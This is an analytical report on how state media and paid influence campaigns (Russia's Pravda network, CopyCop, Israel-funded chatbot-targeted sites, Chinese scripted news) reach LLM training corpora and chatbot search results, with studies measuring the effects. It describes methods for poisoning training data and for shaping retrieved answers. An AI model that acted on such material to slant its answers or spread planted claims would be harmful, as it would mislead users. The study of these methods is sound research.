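Common Crawl is a public archive, so anyone can check whether it contains the Pravda network's pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, searched it for material from several Russian and Chinese operations. The study then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had memorised this material, by prompting it with the opening sentences of known articles. It used a base model because training a model as an assistant can hide what it has memorised.

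| Material | In Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No proper test possible, as most of the text is too recent |
| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's site "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 archived pages in 2023 | No |
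| Websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | No |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

Some of the thousandfold rise in Pravda pages reported in the audit probably reflects the network's move in 2024 from separate domains for each country to a single parent domain. A new domain starts with no archived pages and few links. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software began to rate the site more highly around November 2024.

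Forty thousand pages are a small part of the archive. One monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if a single crawl had collected all 40,000, they would make up one page in 50,000. They are also a small part of the site's output. The English site had already published 257,800 articles by April 2025, so the archive held fewer than one in six of them that November. But Pravda's share could be much larger on a narrow subject that few others write about in English.

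The audit searched the raw archive, not a filtered corpus, and filtering could remove much of what it found. Deduplication across the whole collection would cut an English article on fifty Pravda sites to about one copy, so the extra sites would add little or nothing. If the text came word for word from TASS, the remaining copy may be TASS's own. Deduplication would keep translations, because software that compares wording won't match an English article with its Russian original. Pravda's most distinctive contribution to a corpus is therefore probably Telegram posts translated into languages their authors never used, though quality filters might reject the clumsier ones.

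The model test provides almost no evidence about Pravda. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, six months after the five original sites opened. Those sites had published 152,464 articles by 19 September 2023, so some of their text is old enough to be in that data, but DFRLab judged that most of the network's output came too late for a meaningful evaluation. The audit does not show that this model or any other has learned from a Pravda page.

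The RT article makes a better test because it dates from January 2023. It promotes a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab says there is little reporting on this subject from outside Russia. Llama's nearly verbatim continuation is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on the article. The copy could have come from any site that reprinted it, not necessarily from Common Crawl's 17 captures. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving explains the result, which is plausible because models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. However, this is only one article, and the audit gives no success rate for RT's articles in general.

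DFRLab reasonably concludes from the failure with Doppelgänger's site that an archived page does not necessarily end up in a model. But it also says that the operation "has made little progress in compromising LLMs", which the test cannot establish. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or Llama may have been trained on its articles without memorising them because they were too rare. The figure of 10,000 covers the whole site, so each article may have been captured only once or twice, whereas one RT article was captured at least 17 times.

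Glassbridge is the name Google's threat intelligence team gave in 2024 to a group of connected PR firms that distribute Chinese state media content, sometimes through sites that pose as independent news outlets. Their pages load the article with JavaScript code, which runs in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it saved only the empty frame of each page. The firms apparently had human visitors in mind, or at least did not check what a crawler would save.

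Paid press releases on the same sites did not depend on JavaScript, so Common Crawl archived them normally. Llama could reproduce one from March 2023, in which CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War just as President Biden was due to host a summit on democracy. It could also reproduce the phone numbers and web addresses of PR companies linked to Glassbridge. The CGTN release had also gone out through PR Newswire, a large commercial service whose releases many websites republish. Meta may well have trained the model on one of those copies, in which case Glassbridge's own sites made no difference to its ability to reproduce the release.

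DFRLab nonetheless says that training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda's pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers. In support, it cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to change a model's behaviour, but that experiment tested a hidden trigger rather than political opinions. The audit's own evidence shows only that state-backed text can reach a large commercial model, and that Pravda pages are now in an archive that many developers use.

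### Links from Wikipedia

Pravda's claims could also reach a training corpus through pages on other sites that cite the network. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four-fifths of the links were in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580), while the English edition had 133.

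Training on a Wikipedia article includes its text but not the pages it links to, so a false claim spreads this way only if an editor has written it into the article. Most of the links led to Crimea News, one of the old local portals, and many supported ordinary biographies or accounts of regional politics. Ukrainian editors also used the network's sites as sources for articles on Russian military losses.

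Similar biographies cite the network in several languages, which DFRLab sees as a sign of coordination. But volunteers translating articles between editions would produce the same pattern. A French case looks more suspicious. In December 2023, a user added two Pravda articles as sources to a page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page was created. VIGINUM, which found the edit, does not say who the user was.

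On X, too, many links to Pravda come from its critics. DFRLab found that 153 Community Notes, the corrections users attach to misleading posts, cited the network, mostly to expose false stories. A count of links therefore exaggerates how many people trust the sites. But even a link from a critic may help the network slightly, because Common Crawl prioritises sites that are well connected to the rest of the web.

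### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

Some Russian operations write new articles instead of copying old ones. Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian campaign that spreads invented or distorted news, largely through CopyCop, a network of sites that look like news outlets. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites and found traces of a language model's instructions on 50 of the sites.

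In one article the operators accidentally published a ten-point checklist of their instructions to the model, which included rewriting an existing article in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and writing positively about Putin. The model had ticked off each point and added a note that the instruction about French economic problems did not apply. Further tests by Icard and colleagues suggested that the operators used models from Meta's Llama 3 family, and possibly some from the French company Mistral.

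This is much stronger evidence of intent to persuade than anything known about Pravda, but the checklist contains nothing about influencing other language models. Some of the sites imitate well-known newspapers such as *Le Monde*, which suggests the operators want to fool people.

The articles may nonetheless be better suited to training corpora than Pravda's. About 10% of them share more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of articles from a mainstream French publisher. The other 90% differ enough in wording that most would probably survive deduplication.

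## Who has paid for text written for chatbots?

A public contract shows what the government of Israel wanted from chatbots, whereas the Pravda network's aims have to be inferred. In the contract, from August 2025, an American firm working for Israel agreed to build websites that would influence conversations with chatbots. A year later, a second firm launched a website for Israel that looks like a research institute's and is easy for chatbots to quote.

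### Clock Tower X

Both firms had to disclose their work under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law that requires anyone working for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. Registrants must file their contracts and copies of what they distribute. Knowingly filing a false statement is a crime, so the filings are good evidence of what each firm agreed to do.

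Clock Tower X is the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length. It signed its contract on 27 August 2025 with Havas Media, part of a French advertising group that was working for Israel, as O'Dwyer's reported in *Trump's Ex-Digital Guru Works to Combat Antisemitism* (2025). The stated purpose was a nationwide American campaign against antisemitism. The contract commits the firm to deploying "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to a clause quoted by Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist US foreign policy.

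GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT. The wording is clumsy, but it almost certainly means changing how chatbots present a subject. It does not mention training.

The chatbot work was part of a larger advertising campaign. Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the campaign also included at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio clips or texts a month, 5,000 variants of them, and 50 million paid views. Four-fifths of the content was for young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the contract also required Clock Tower X to place its messages with Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

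Press accounts put the value of the contract at $6 million, $9 million or $46.5 million, and the filings explain most of the difference. Israel first agreed to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, or $6 million. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) says an update in December raised this to $9 million. The Washington Examiner describes the newer contract as a lump sum of $6 million plus $3 million for advertising. If that $9 million came on top of the original $6 million, the total would be $15 million, the same amount Havas had paid Clock Tower X by 3 March 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026).

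The largest sum is in Clock Tower X's contract update of June 2026, which sets a fee of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. Adding the $15 million already paid gives $46.5 million, which Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) presents as the value of a contract to influence chatbots. But the update labels every monthly payment "Digital Advertising" and doesn't show how much went to the websites, which may have cost a small fraction of the total.

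The number of websites is less settled. The Washington Examiner names eleven:

- Allyvia, Econora, Innovascope and Culturavia, about Israel's alliance with the United States, its economy, technology and culture
- Paxpoint, Compassion Pulse, Justorium and Cognitura, about peace, the human cost of war, law and radical groups
- Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction, which present themselves as fact-checkers
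- Truth About Iran, which was new when the newspaper wrote about it

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* counts nine sites and names two, both among the eleven listed above. The Guardian counts seven and names none. The eleven are the easiest to verify, and the lower counts may leave out sites that opened late or that the journalists didn't check.

The sites look like separate organisations, but each has a notice at the bottom. An Allyvia page included in Clock Tower X's February 2026 filing praises an American plan for a nuclear power plant in Israel. Its notice says the material is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". Few people see these notices, since most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News.

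The network can respond to events quickly. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026, and Shaw found that within days the sites were publishing articles in which Iranians welcomed the strikes. Early articles on a new subject have less competition, so a chatbot that searches the web is more likely to find them.

### The trade in chatbot answers

Companies were already paying for this kind of work. Generative engine optimisation grew out of search engine optimisation, the older business of getting pages to the top of Google's results. A chatbot usually retrieves only a few pages for each answer, so publishers who want theirs included need pages that rank well, match the wording of a likely question, and contain passages that answer it on their own.

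Parscale's team hired Market Brew, a company in which his firm invests, to find out what kind of text works on chatbots. According to Axios, the team built an imitation AI platform and found that it favoured pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. These features also help human readers, so they are weak evidence that a page was written for chatbots. Pages that do well on the imitation may not do well on ChatGPT, because outsiders can't see how OpenAI's search system chooses pages.

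Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that it was a "misconception" that anyone could persuade AI systems directly. He described the work as making information easier for a chatbot to retrieve when someone asks a question. This fits the first contract, which lasted only four months. Influencing a chatbot through training takes far longer, because a new page has no effect until developers collect text for another model and finish training it.

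Other firms sell similar services to ordinary businesses. Res advertises a platform that helps companies "get cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude, and Gemini". Piro, a New York media production company, sells what it calls AI Story Optimization. In a description quoted in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Piro says it maps the Reddit threads, video transcripts, product reviews and forums that chatbots draw on, and scores each by how much it affects chatbots' answers about a client.

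According to its website, Piro then writes material "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" and publishes it on the client's site or on "trusted third-party properties we build". A manufacturer that explains its product clearly on its own website misleads nobody, but when Piro builds a site for a client and presents it as a third party's, readers and chatbots may take it for independent confirmation. These advertisements show that firms sell such services, but not that the services work.

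### The Hanover Institute

Piro and Res both worked on the website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Politico first reported on 14 August 2026. The Guardian found no legal entity of that name in any jurisdiction, and the site lists no address or staff. Piro runs the site for Havas, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency.

According to 404 Media, Havas invoiced $900,000 for the project on 30 April and $100,000 in June. This explains why some reports give the price as $900,000 and others as $1 million. The larger invoice also covers audience research, scripts and distribution on social media, so the money may have paid for more than the website.

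The Guardian counted 124 reports on the site, totalling more than 560,000 words, published between 6 and 14 August. Seventy-three of them appeared on 12 and 13 August. Some may have been written weeks earlier. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is dated 26 June and marked as updated on 6 August, the day the site began publishing. Either Piro had prepared it in advance or the earlier date is false.

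Language models probably wrote much of this text. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classed everything except the bibliographies in the three articles 404 Media tested as machine-written. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged all twelve articles that Responsible Statecraft tested, eleven with high confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but 73 long reports in two days would be remarkable for human writers.

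All but one of the headlines begin with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The report on YouTube explainers has a list of key findings, tables, a methods section and frequently asked questions with short answers that a chatbot could copy into its own replies. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft in *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which these articles all have.

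Hanover's llms.txt, a file meant to describe a site's contents for AI systems, is stronger evidence of the site's purpose. The Guardian found that the first version was Res's standard file and didn't mention Hanover. Someone later replaced it with a version written for the site. Res's founder, Hai Tran, had registered with the Justice Department on 22 July as Piro's subcontractor on the Israeli account.

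According to Responsible Statecraft, however, Piro's agreement never mentions influencing AI. Piro's filing describes "factual, source-supported informational materials intended to educate the U.S. public". The evidence that Hanover aims at chatbots is therefore the file, the subcontractor and the service that Piro advertises. Together these are strong evidence, much stronger than the evidence against Pravda, but of the two contracts, only Clock Tower X's states that aim.

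Hanover's text rarely relies on false statements to favour Israel. In 20 of the reports, the response to human rights organisations' accusations of genocide or apartheid against Israel is that no court has reached a verdict. In 55, casualty or aid figures carry a caution that their source is "a party to the events", a phrase applied to both Israeli and Palestinian figures. The Guardian also found 454 citations, across 88 reports, of a single study of antisemitic Facebook comments in Britain, France and Germany. Some of these reports are about land registration or the blockade of Gaza.

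Other reports go against the Israeli government's line. Responsible Statecraft describes one that calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. The explainer study also counts 30 verdicts in line with the Palestinian narrative and 19 with the Israeli one. Concessions like these make the site look neutral. A fact-checker looking only for errors could pass most of such a report and miss the slant in what it emphasises.

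### Did chatbots use the pages?

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but declined to provide data. Journalists' own tests had mixed results.

| Who tested | Chatbot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, in words from a Clock Tower X site | Cited none of the sites |
| Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Prompts intended to produce a citation of the network | Cited none of the sites |
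| Drop Site News | Perplexity | Whether more military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | Answered "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
| Drop Site News | Five chatbots | The latest news from Paxpoint | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the link to Israel; Perplexity and Copilot did not |
| The Guardian | ChatGPT | New research from the Hanover Institute | Linked to four reports and warned of a controversy over funding |

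A question that names Paxpoint or Hanover can't show whether a chatbot would find the site without being given the name. Perplexity's use of Allyvia is more informative because the question didn't mention Allyvia. Drop Site News reports that Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. *Incident 1659* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover's material in answer to neutral questions, but it does not list the questions.

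The failed tests don't contradict these results. They used different chatbots and questions, and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on outside search services, so its results can vary from one moment to the next. A handful of prompts can show that a citation is possible, but not how common it is.

Even a citation does not prove that the page changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia, since many American politicians and newspapers would say the same. To measure the site's influence, a tester would have to ask the question many times both with and without Allyvia among the search results. None of the tests in the table did this.

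ChatGPT's warning about Hanover also came from its search results. The chatbot linked to reporting on the site that the Quincy Institute had published less than two weeks earlier. Critical coverage can therefore change a retrieved answer as quickly as the original campaign did, if the chatbot finds it. A question about starvation in Gaza is less likely to turn up an article about Hanover than a question that names Hanover.

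Israeli officials have been unhappy with the effect on American public opinion, as distinct from the effect on chatbots. In July some told the news site Ynet that the country's public diplomacy had failed, and one said that the government "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse". Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, who has investigated both projects, told the Guardian that Parscale was succeeding with chatbots but was not changing the polls, "which is what Israel actually cares about".

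### The contractors' defence, and the missing notice

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence search engines and chatbots, but denied that this was a foreign influence campaign. He said his sites correct false claims by Iran, and that making sure AI systems have accurate information is "ethical and critical". Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, said his firm puts "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". Israel's foreign ministry said it does not conduct influence operations in the United States and takes great care to follow American law.

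Both contractors also say that they disclose who they work for. The Jerusalem Post agrees that Hanover does so openly, and a footer on every page names Piro, Havas and LaPam. The site says it omits bylines because the subject attracts harassment and because findings should be judged on their sources. But the Guardian reports that after the first press coverage the site added a page admitting that an earlier version had denied any outside funding, and insisting that the denial "was true when it was written". Havas's first invoice for the project is dated more than three months before the site's first reports.

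The defence works for someone who visits the page and reads to the bottom. A person who asks a chatbot sees only the answer, which may draw on one paragraph from the middle of a 4,500-word report. If the answer includes a link, a careful user can follow it and find the notice. Cleveland-Stout said that when he raised the problem with Perplexity, it replied that users could visit the website and judge its trustworthiness for themselves. Few people are likely to do that for every source in every answer.

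The notice is even less likely to survive training. Text extraction tends to discard footers, where FARA notices usually sit, and deduplication might remove a sentence that appears on every page of a site. A model could then learn an article's claims without being trained on the words that identify the article's sponsor. Even if the notice stayed in the training text, nothing in pretraining would make the model repeat it along with the claims.

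### Have the pages reached training data?

The Guardian found that the seven Clock Tower X sites it counted appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's index for July 2026. Hanover did not appear, because its reports went online after that crawl closed.

That is about one page in seven million for a crawl of the usual size, and far below the count for Pravda's English site. The 294 pages may include home pages or several captures of one article, and filtering would probably remove some of the rest. But if Clock Tower X runs eleven sites, the Guardian's search may have missed a few.

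The war in Gaza is also widely written about, by news agencies, governments, charities and millions of private individuals. A few hundred articles would be more likely to influence chatbots on a less-covered topic, such as the planned nuclear power plant.

Cleveland-Stout considers training the more worrying route, because a chatbot that repeats what its model has learned "won't even cite the sources". He is right that a user would then have no link to check. It is unconfirmed whether this has happened. Responsible Statecraft, citing Drop Site News, states that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on Parscale's sites. But a chatbot's citation of Allyvia is evidence of retrieval, not of training, and neither Microsoft nor Google publishes the data that could show whether its model was trained on the sites.

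The payment and the wording of the contract establish that Israel paid for an attempt to change chatbots' answers, but not that the attempt worked. Clock Tower X had a strong incentive to tell Israel, and Axios, that the work was going well.

### Why Israel's contracts are visible

Israel is prominent here in good part because of American disclosure law. The nearest Russian equivalent, the Social Design Agency's plan to feed articles from an imitation Wikipedia to ChatGPT, became known only because someone leaked it. A government that uses its own staff, or hires a company with no registered agents in the United States, leaves no FARA record. Public filings therefore can't show which governments do this most.

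They don't show all of Israel's spending either. While Havas's American subsidiary was a registered agent, it had to itemise what it received for the Israeli account. It ended its registration on 31 October 2025, a week after the group's German company first paid Clock Tower X. The German company counts as the contractors' foreign client and doesn't have to file, so the public record now consists of separate filings by five American firms. The Guardian searched LaPam's published contracts up to 5 August 2026 and found no award to Havas that covered the period of these payments.

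## How much state-directed news do corpora contain that was never aimed at AI?

State broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies supply several hundred thousand English pages to a single crawl, compared with the 294 from Clock Tower X's sites. The state outlets write for people, and most began doing so long before chatbots existed.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this kind of text from the corpus to the chatbot. They report six linked studies, five of them about China.

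### Official wording on the Chinese web

China suits this research because its government scripts news in ways outsiders can trace. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies sometimes direct newspapers to print text officials have written. In earlier work, some of the same researchers searched about 10 million articles from party and commercial newspapers, dated 2012 to 2022, and attributed 530,694 of them to such directives. These attributions are predictions, so some will be wrong.

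Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries news from approved sources. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Publicity Department. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 622,000 articles of state-coordinated media from the two collections.

The researchers then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training corpus in 167 languages whose creators cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has 189.5 million documents. They divided every document into overlapping runs of five words and measured how many runs it shared with each official article. If no run occurs twice in the same document, their measure, called cosine similarity, comes to

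similarity = s / √(m × n)

Here m and n are the numbers of runs in the two documents, and s is the number they share. The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no run in common.

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two documents of equal length reach 0.2 when they share a fifth of their runs. A short article copied whole into a page 25 times as long also just reaches 0.2. The threshold has to be fairly low because web pages also contain menus, advertisements and other articles. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a third text, and the other judged that 94.8% did. Some of the weakest matches are therefore probably coincidences.

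About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at close to that average rate. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for plenums of the Party's Central Committee, the meetings at which the leadership sets out policy. A model trained on this corpus would learn about those meetings from documents nearly a quarter of which contain official wording.

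Waight and colleagues say that this 1.64% share is about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it mixes two methods. Matching text finds copies of an article on any website, whereas the Wikipedia figure, 0.0402%, counts only pages at Wikipedia's own address. In a fairer comparison in the article's supplement, the researchers matched the text of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same way and found matches in 0.13% of the corpus. By that measure, official wording is about 12 times as common.

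The figure of 41 does hold for Chinese government and court websites. They supply 1.65% of the documents, according to the project's web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*. That is 41 times Wikipedia's share, and here both shares are based on counts of web addresses.

### Why a list of state websites misses most of it

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a government web address or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites. The ten websites with the most matches include those of the Xinhua news agency and the State Council, China's cabinet, but also a site for reading novels, a biotech company's site and a machine manufacturer's. Blocking the domains of state outlets would leave most of this text in the corpus.

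Most of the matching documents share only passages with an official article. Waight and colleagues think that stock phrases spreading across the Chinese web explain more of the matches than reprinted scripts do. For example, a company announcing that its staff have studied Xi's latest speech may well copy several sentences from a newspaper, though no official told it what to write. The 1.64% therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and the share that officials wrote themselves must be smaller.

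The figure is too low in another respect, because it covers only the scripts the researchers identified and the articles from one app. They also compared a 5% sample of the corpus with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and 89,793 transcripts of state television's evening news. Match rates were higher on every subject, including football and the weather. Much of what a state news agency publishes is ordinary news, so a match with Xinhua is weaker evidence of persuasion than a match with a script.

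### Have commercial models learned it?

Waight and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorisation. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of the official articles and the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the continuation into the real ending meant editing fewer than 40% of the characters.

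Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, and they completed the ordinary phrases no more often. This is good evidence that the models learned official language, but many of the phrases are slogans, such as a call to follow "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era". A model could learn a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quotes it.

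A harder test used random three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least 30 newspapers on a single day. The five models completed 37 different passages, some more than once, for 50 successes in total. The supplement prints all 50, and some are weak. In four, the prompt already contains most of the answer because the newspaper printed a photo caption and then repeated it as the opening of the story, so a model could succeed by copying from the prompt. One of these four is Claude 3 Sonnet's only success. Several other successes are telegrams of condolence, which follow a fixed formula.

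The evidence is much stronger in the best cases. Claude 3 Opus reproduced word for word the end of a passage about training legal officials to be loyal to the Party, the state, the people and the law, and it made almost no mistakes in a passage about epidemic control. Anthropic almost certainly trained the model on those passages, whether it collected them from a newspaper or from one of the many sites that copy newspapers. Scripted text has therefore reached at least one closed American model, though the test can't measure how much.

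### What more training on scripted news did to one model

To look for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its original training data included very little Chinese, so it probably contained almost no official Chinese text.

They trained three versions on different Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
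- random pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any official matches

All three then received the same assistant training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received only the assistant training, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

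If the extra documents had no effect, the new version should win about half of its comparisons with the original. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of comparisons in Chinese. The versions trained on other state-controlled news and on random pages also became more favourable than the original, but by less. The scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events, so the exact wording seems to matter as well as the subject. The result for random pages shows that some of the change came from learning Chinese text of any kind.

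One question shows how far the versions diverged after 64,000 documents each:

| Extra training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?", in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

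Training in Chinese also changed answers in other languages and scripts. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, smaller in Japanese, and smaller still in Korean. In that order, they share fewer and fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese articles. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese answers did.

The 80% is not an estimate of what happened to ChatGPT. The experiment trained the model on the articles last, and text that comes late in training tends to have more influence than earlier text. The articles were also the only new material at that stage, whereas a developer would mix them with billions of other documents. A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a small, consistent shift could produce a high score. Waight and colleagues claim only to have shown a plausible mechanism.

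### The same question in Chinese and English

If official text influences commercial models, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because answers draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, then asked nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, to judge which was more positive.

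For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, although most assistants preferred the Chinese version for some of these questions and the English version for others.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher percentage. GPT-4o and Opus judged answers from their own model families, which is a potential weakness, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgements barely changed them.

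Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which fits the friendly coverage both governments get in China's official press. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

Waight and colleagues got similar results with questions from real users. They took 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese political requests from WildChat, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and only 30% were for information or an opinion. Some of this writing may end up on the web, where it would look like the users' independent work.

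These audits show a difference between languages but not its cause. Chinese people who write without any instruction may describe their government more warmly than English speakers do, and a model would learn that too. Developers may also put more effort into assistant training in English. Waight and colleagues describe the first explanation as the main one they need to rule out. The Llama experiment helps, because scripted articles had a larger effect than random Chinese pages, but it can't establish how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude comes from scripts.

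The gap is also much smaller than the difference between an American model and a Chinese one. DeepSeek-R1, from a company that the Chinese government regulates directly, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China, in English as well as in Chinese. This difference may come from DeepSeek-R1's corpus, its later training, or both.

### Thirty-seven other countries

A pattern found only in Chinese could have many explanations specific to China. The sixth study therefore compared 37 countries, excluding China and Russia, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a national language. This threshold made it likely that the local press was an important source of text about local politics. The countries include Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Iceland.

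Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, each in English and in the local language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the local-language one was slightly more critical.

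To check whether models are simply more polite in certain languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the pattern. The original pattern still held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Governments that control newspapers often also punish critics, and frightened people write carefully without being told what to say. The friendlier answers could come from state media, from self-censorship by private citizens, or from the absence of articles nobody dared to publish. All three result from political control, but only state media is text that a government directed.

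The models in these studies are two or more generations old. Waight and colleagues report that, with the newest models available when the article came out, they reproduced the memorisation results, the Chinese-English audit and the comparison of countries.

### Did anyone mean to influence the models?

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The dates support this view, since the scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022 and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. The Publicity Department wrote the scripts to persuade newspaper readers, and there is no sign that it had language models in mind.

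In this view, the process resembles data poisoning without the intent to poison. An institution can influence models by publishing a lot of consistent text in a language that has little other text. Waight and colleagues found signs of the same effect in a small study of 41 vaccination schedules published by health authorities around the world. Hardly anyone would call a vaccination schedule propaganda, and a parent would want their own country's schedule rather than another's.

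The researchers also concede that none of their six studies is decisive and that each has other, possibly harmless, explanations, but they argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all six. They have direct evidence that corpora contain official text. To argue that this text affects commercial chatbots, they combine an experiment on a small model with audits of large ones. A rival explanation, that Chinese text in general is friendlier to China, also fits both audits and part of the experiment, so the six studies are less independent than they appear.

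Whether or not governments have deliberately used state media to influence chatbots before, they now have a reason to. Officials who read the *Nature* article will learn that their state's newspapers may already be influencing foreign chatbots, and that publishing more, without a paywall, might increase the effect.

### State media from 136 countries

Li and colleagues looked at far more countries, using the simpler method of counting pages by web address. Their collection, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from FineWeb. The English pages come from crawls between 2013 and 2025, and those in other languages from crawls up to mid-2024.

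State media is a tiny part of the English corpus. Its share was 0.36% of pages in 2013, rose to about 0.6% in early 2017 and fell to 0.19% in 2025. These are shares of all web pages, including shops and recipes. State media's share of news pages must be higher, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it.

The share is often much larger in languages with less text online. The last column of the table gives the share that comes from outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

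| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda. Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and Māori depend on independent public broadcasters, which may be those languages' best source of well-edited text. Several governments, including the United States through Radio Free Asia, publish news in Uyghur, so the language's 17.8% share doesn't reflect Chinese influence alone.

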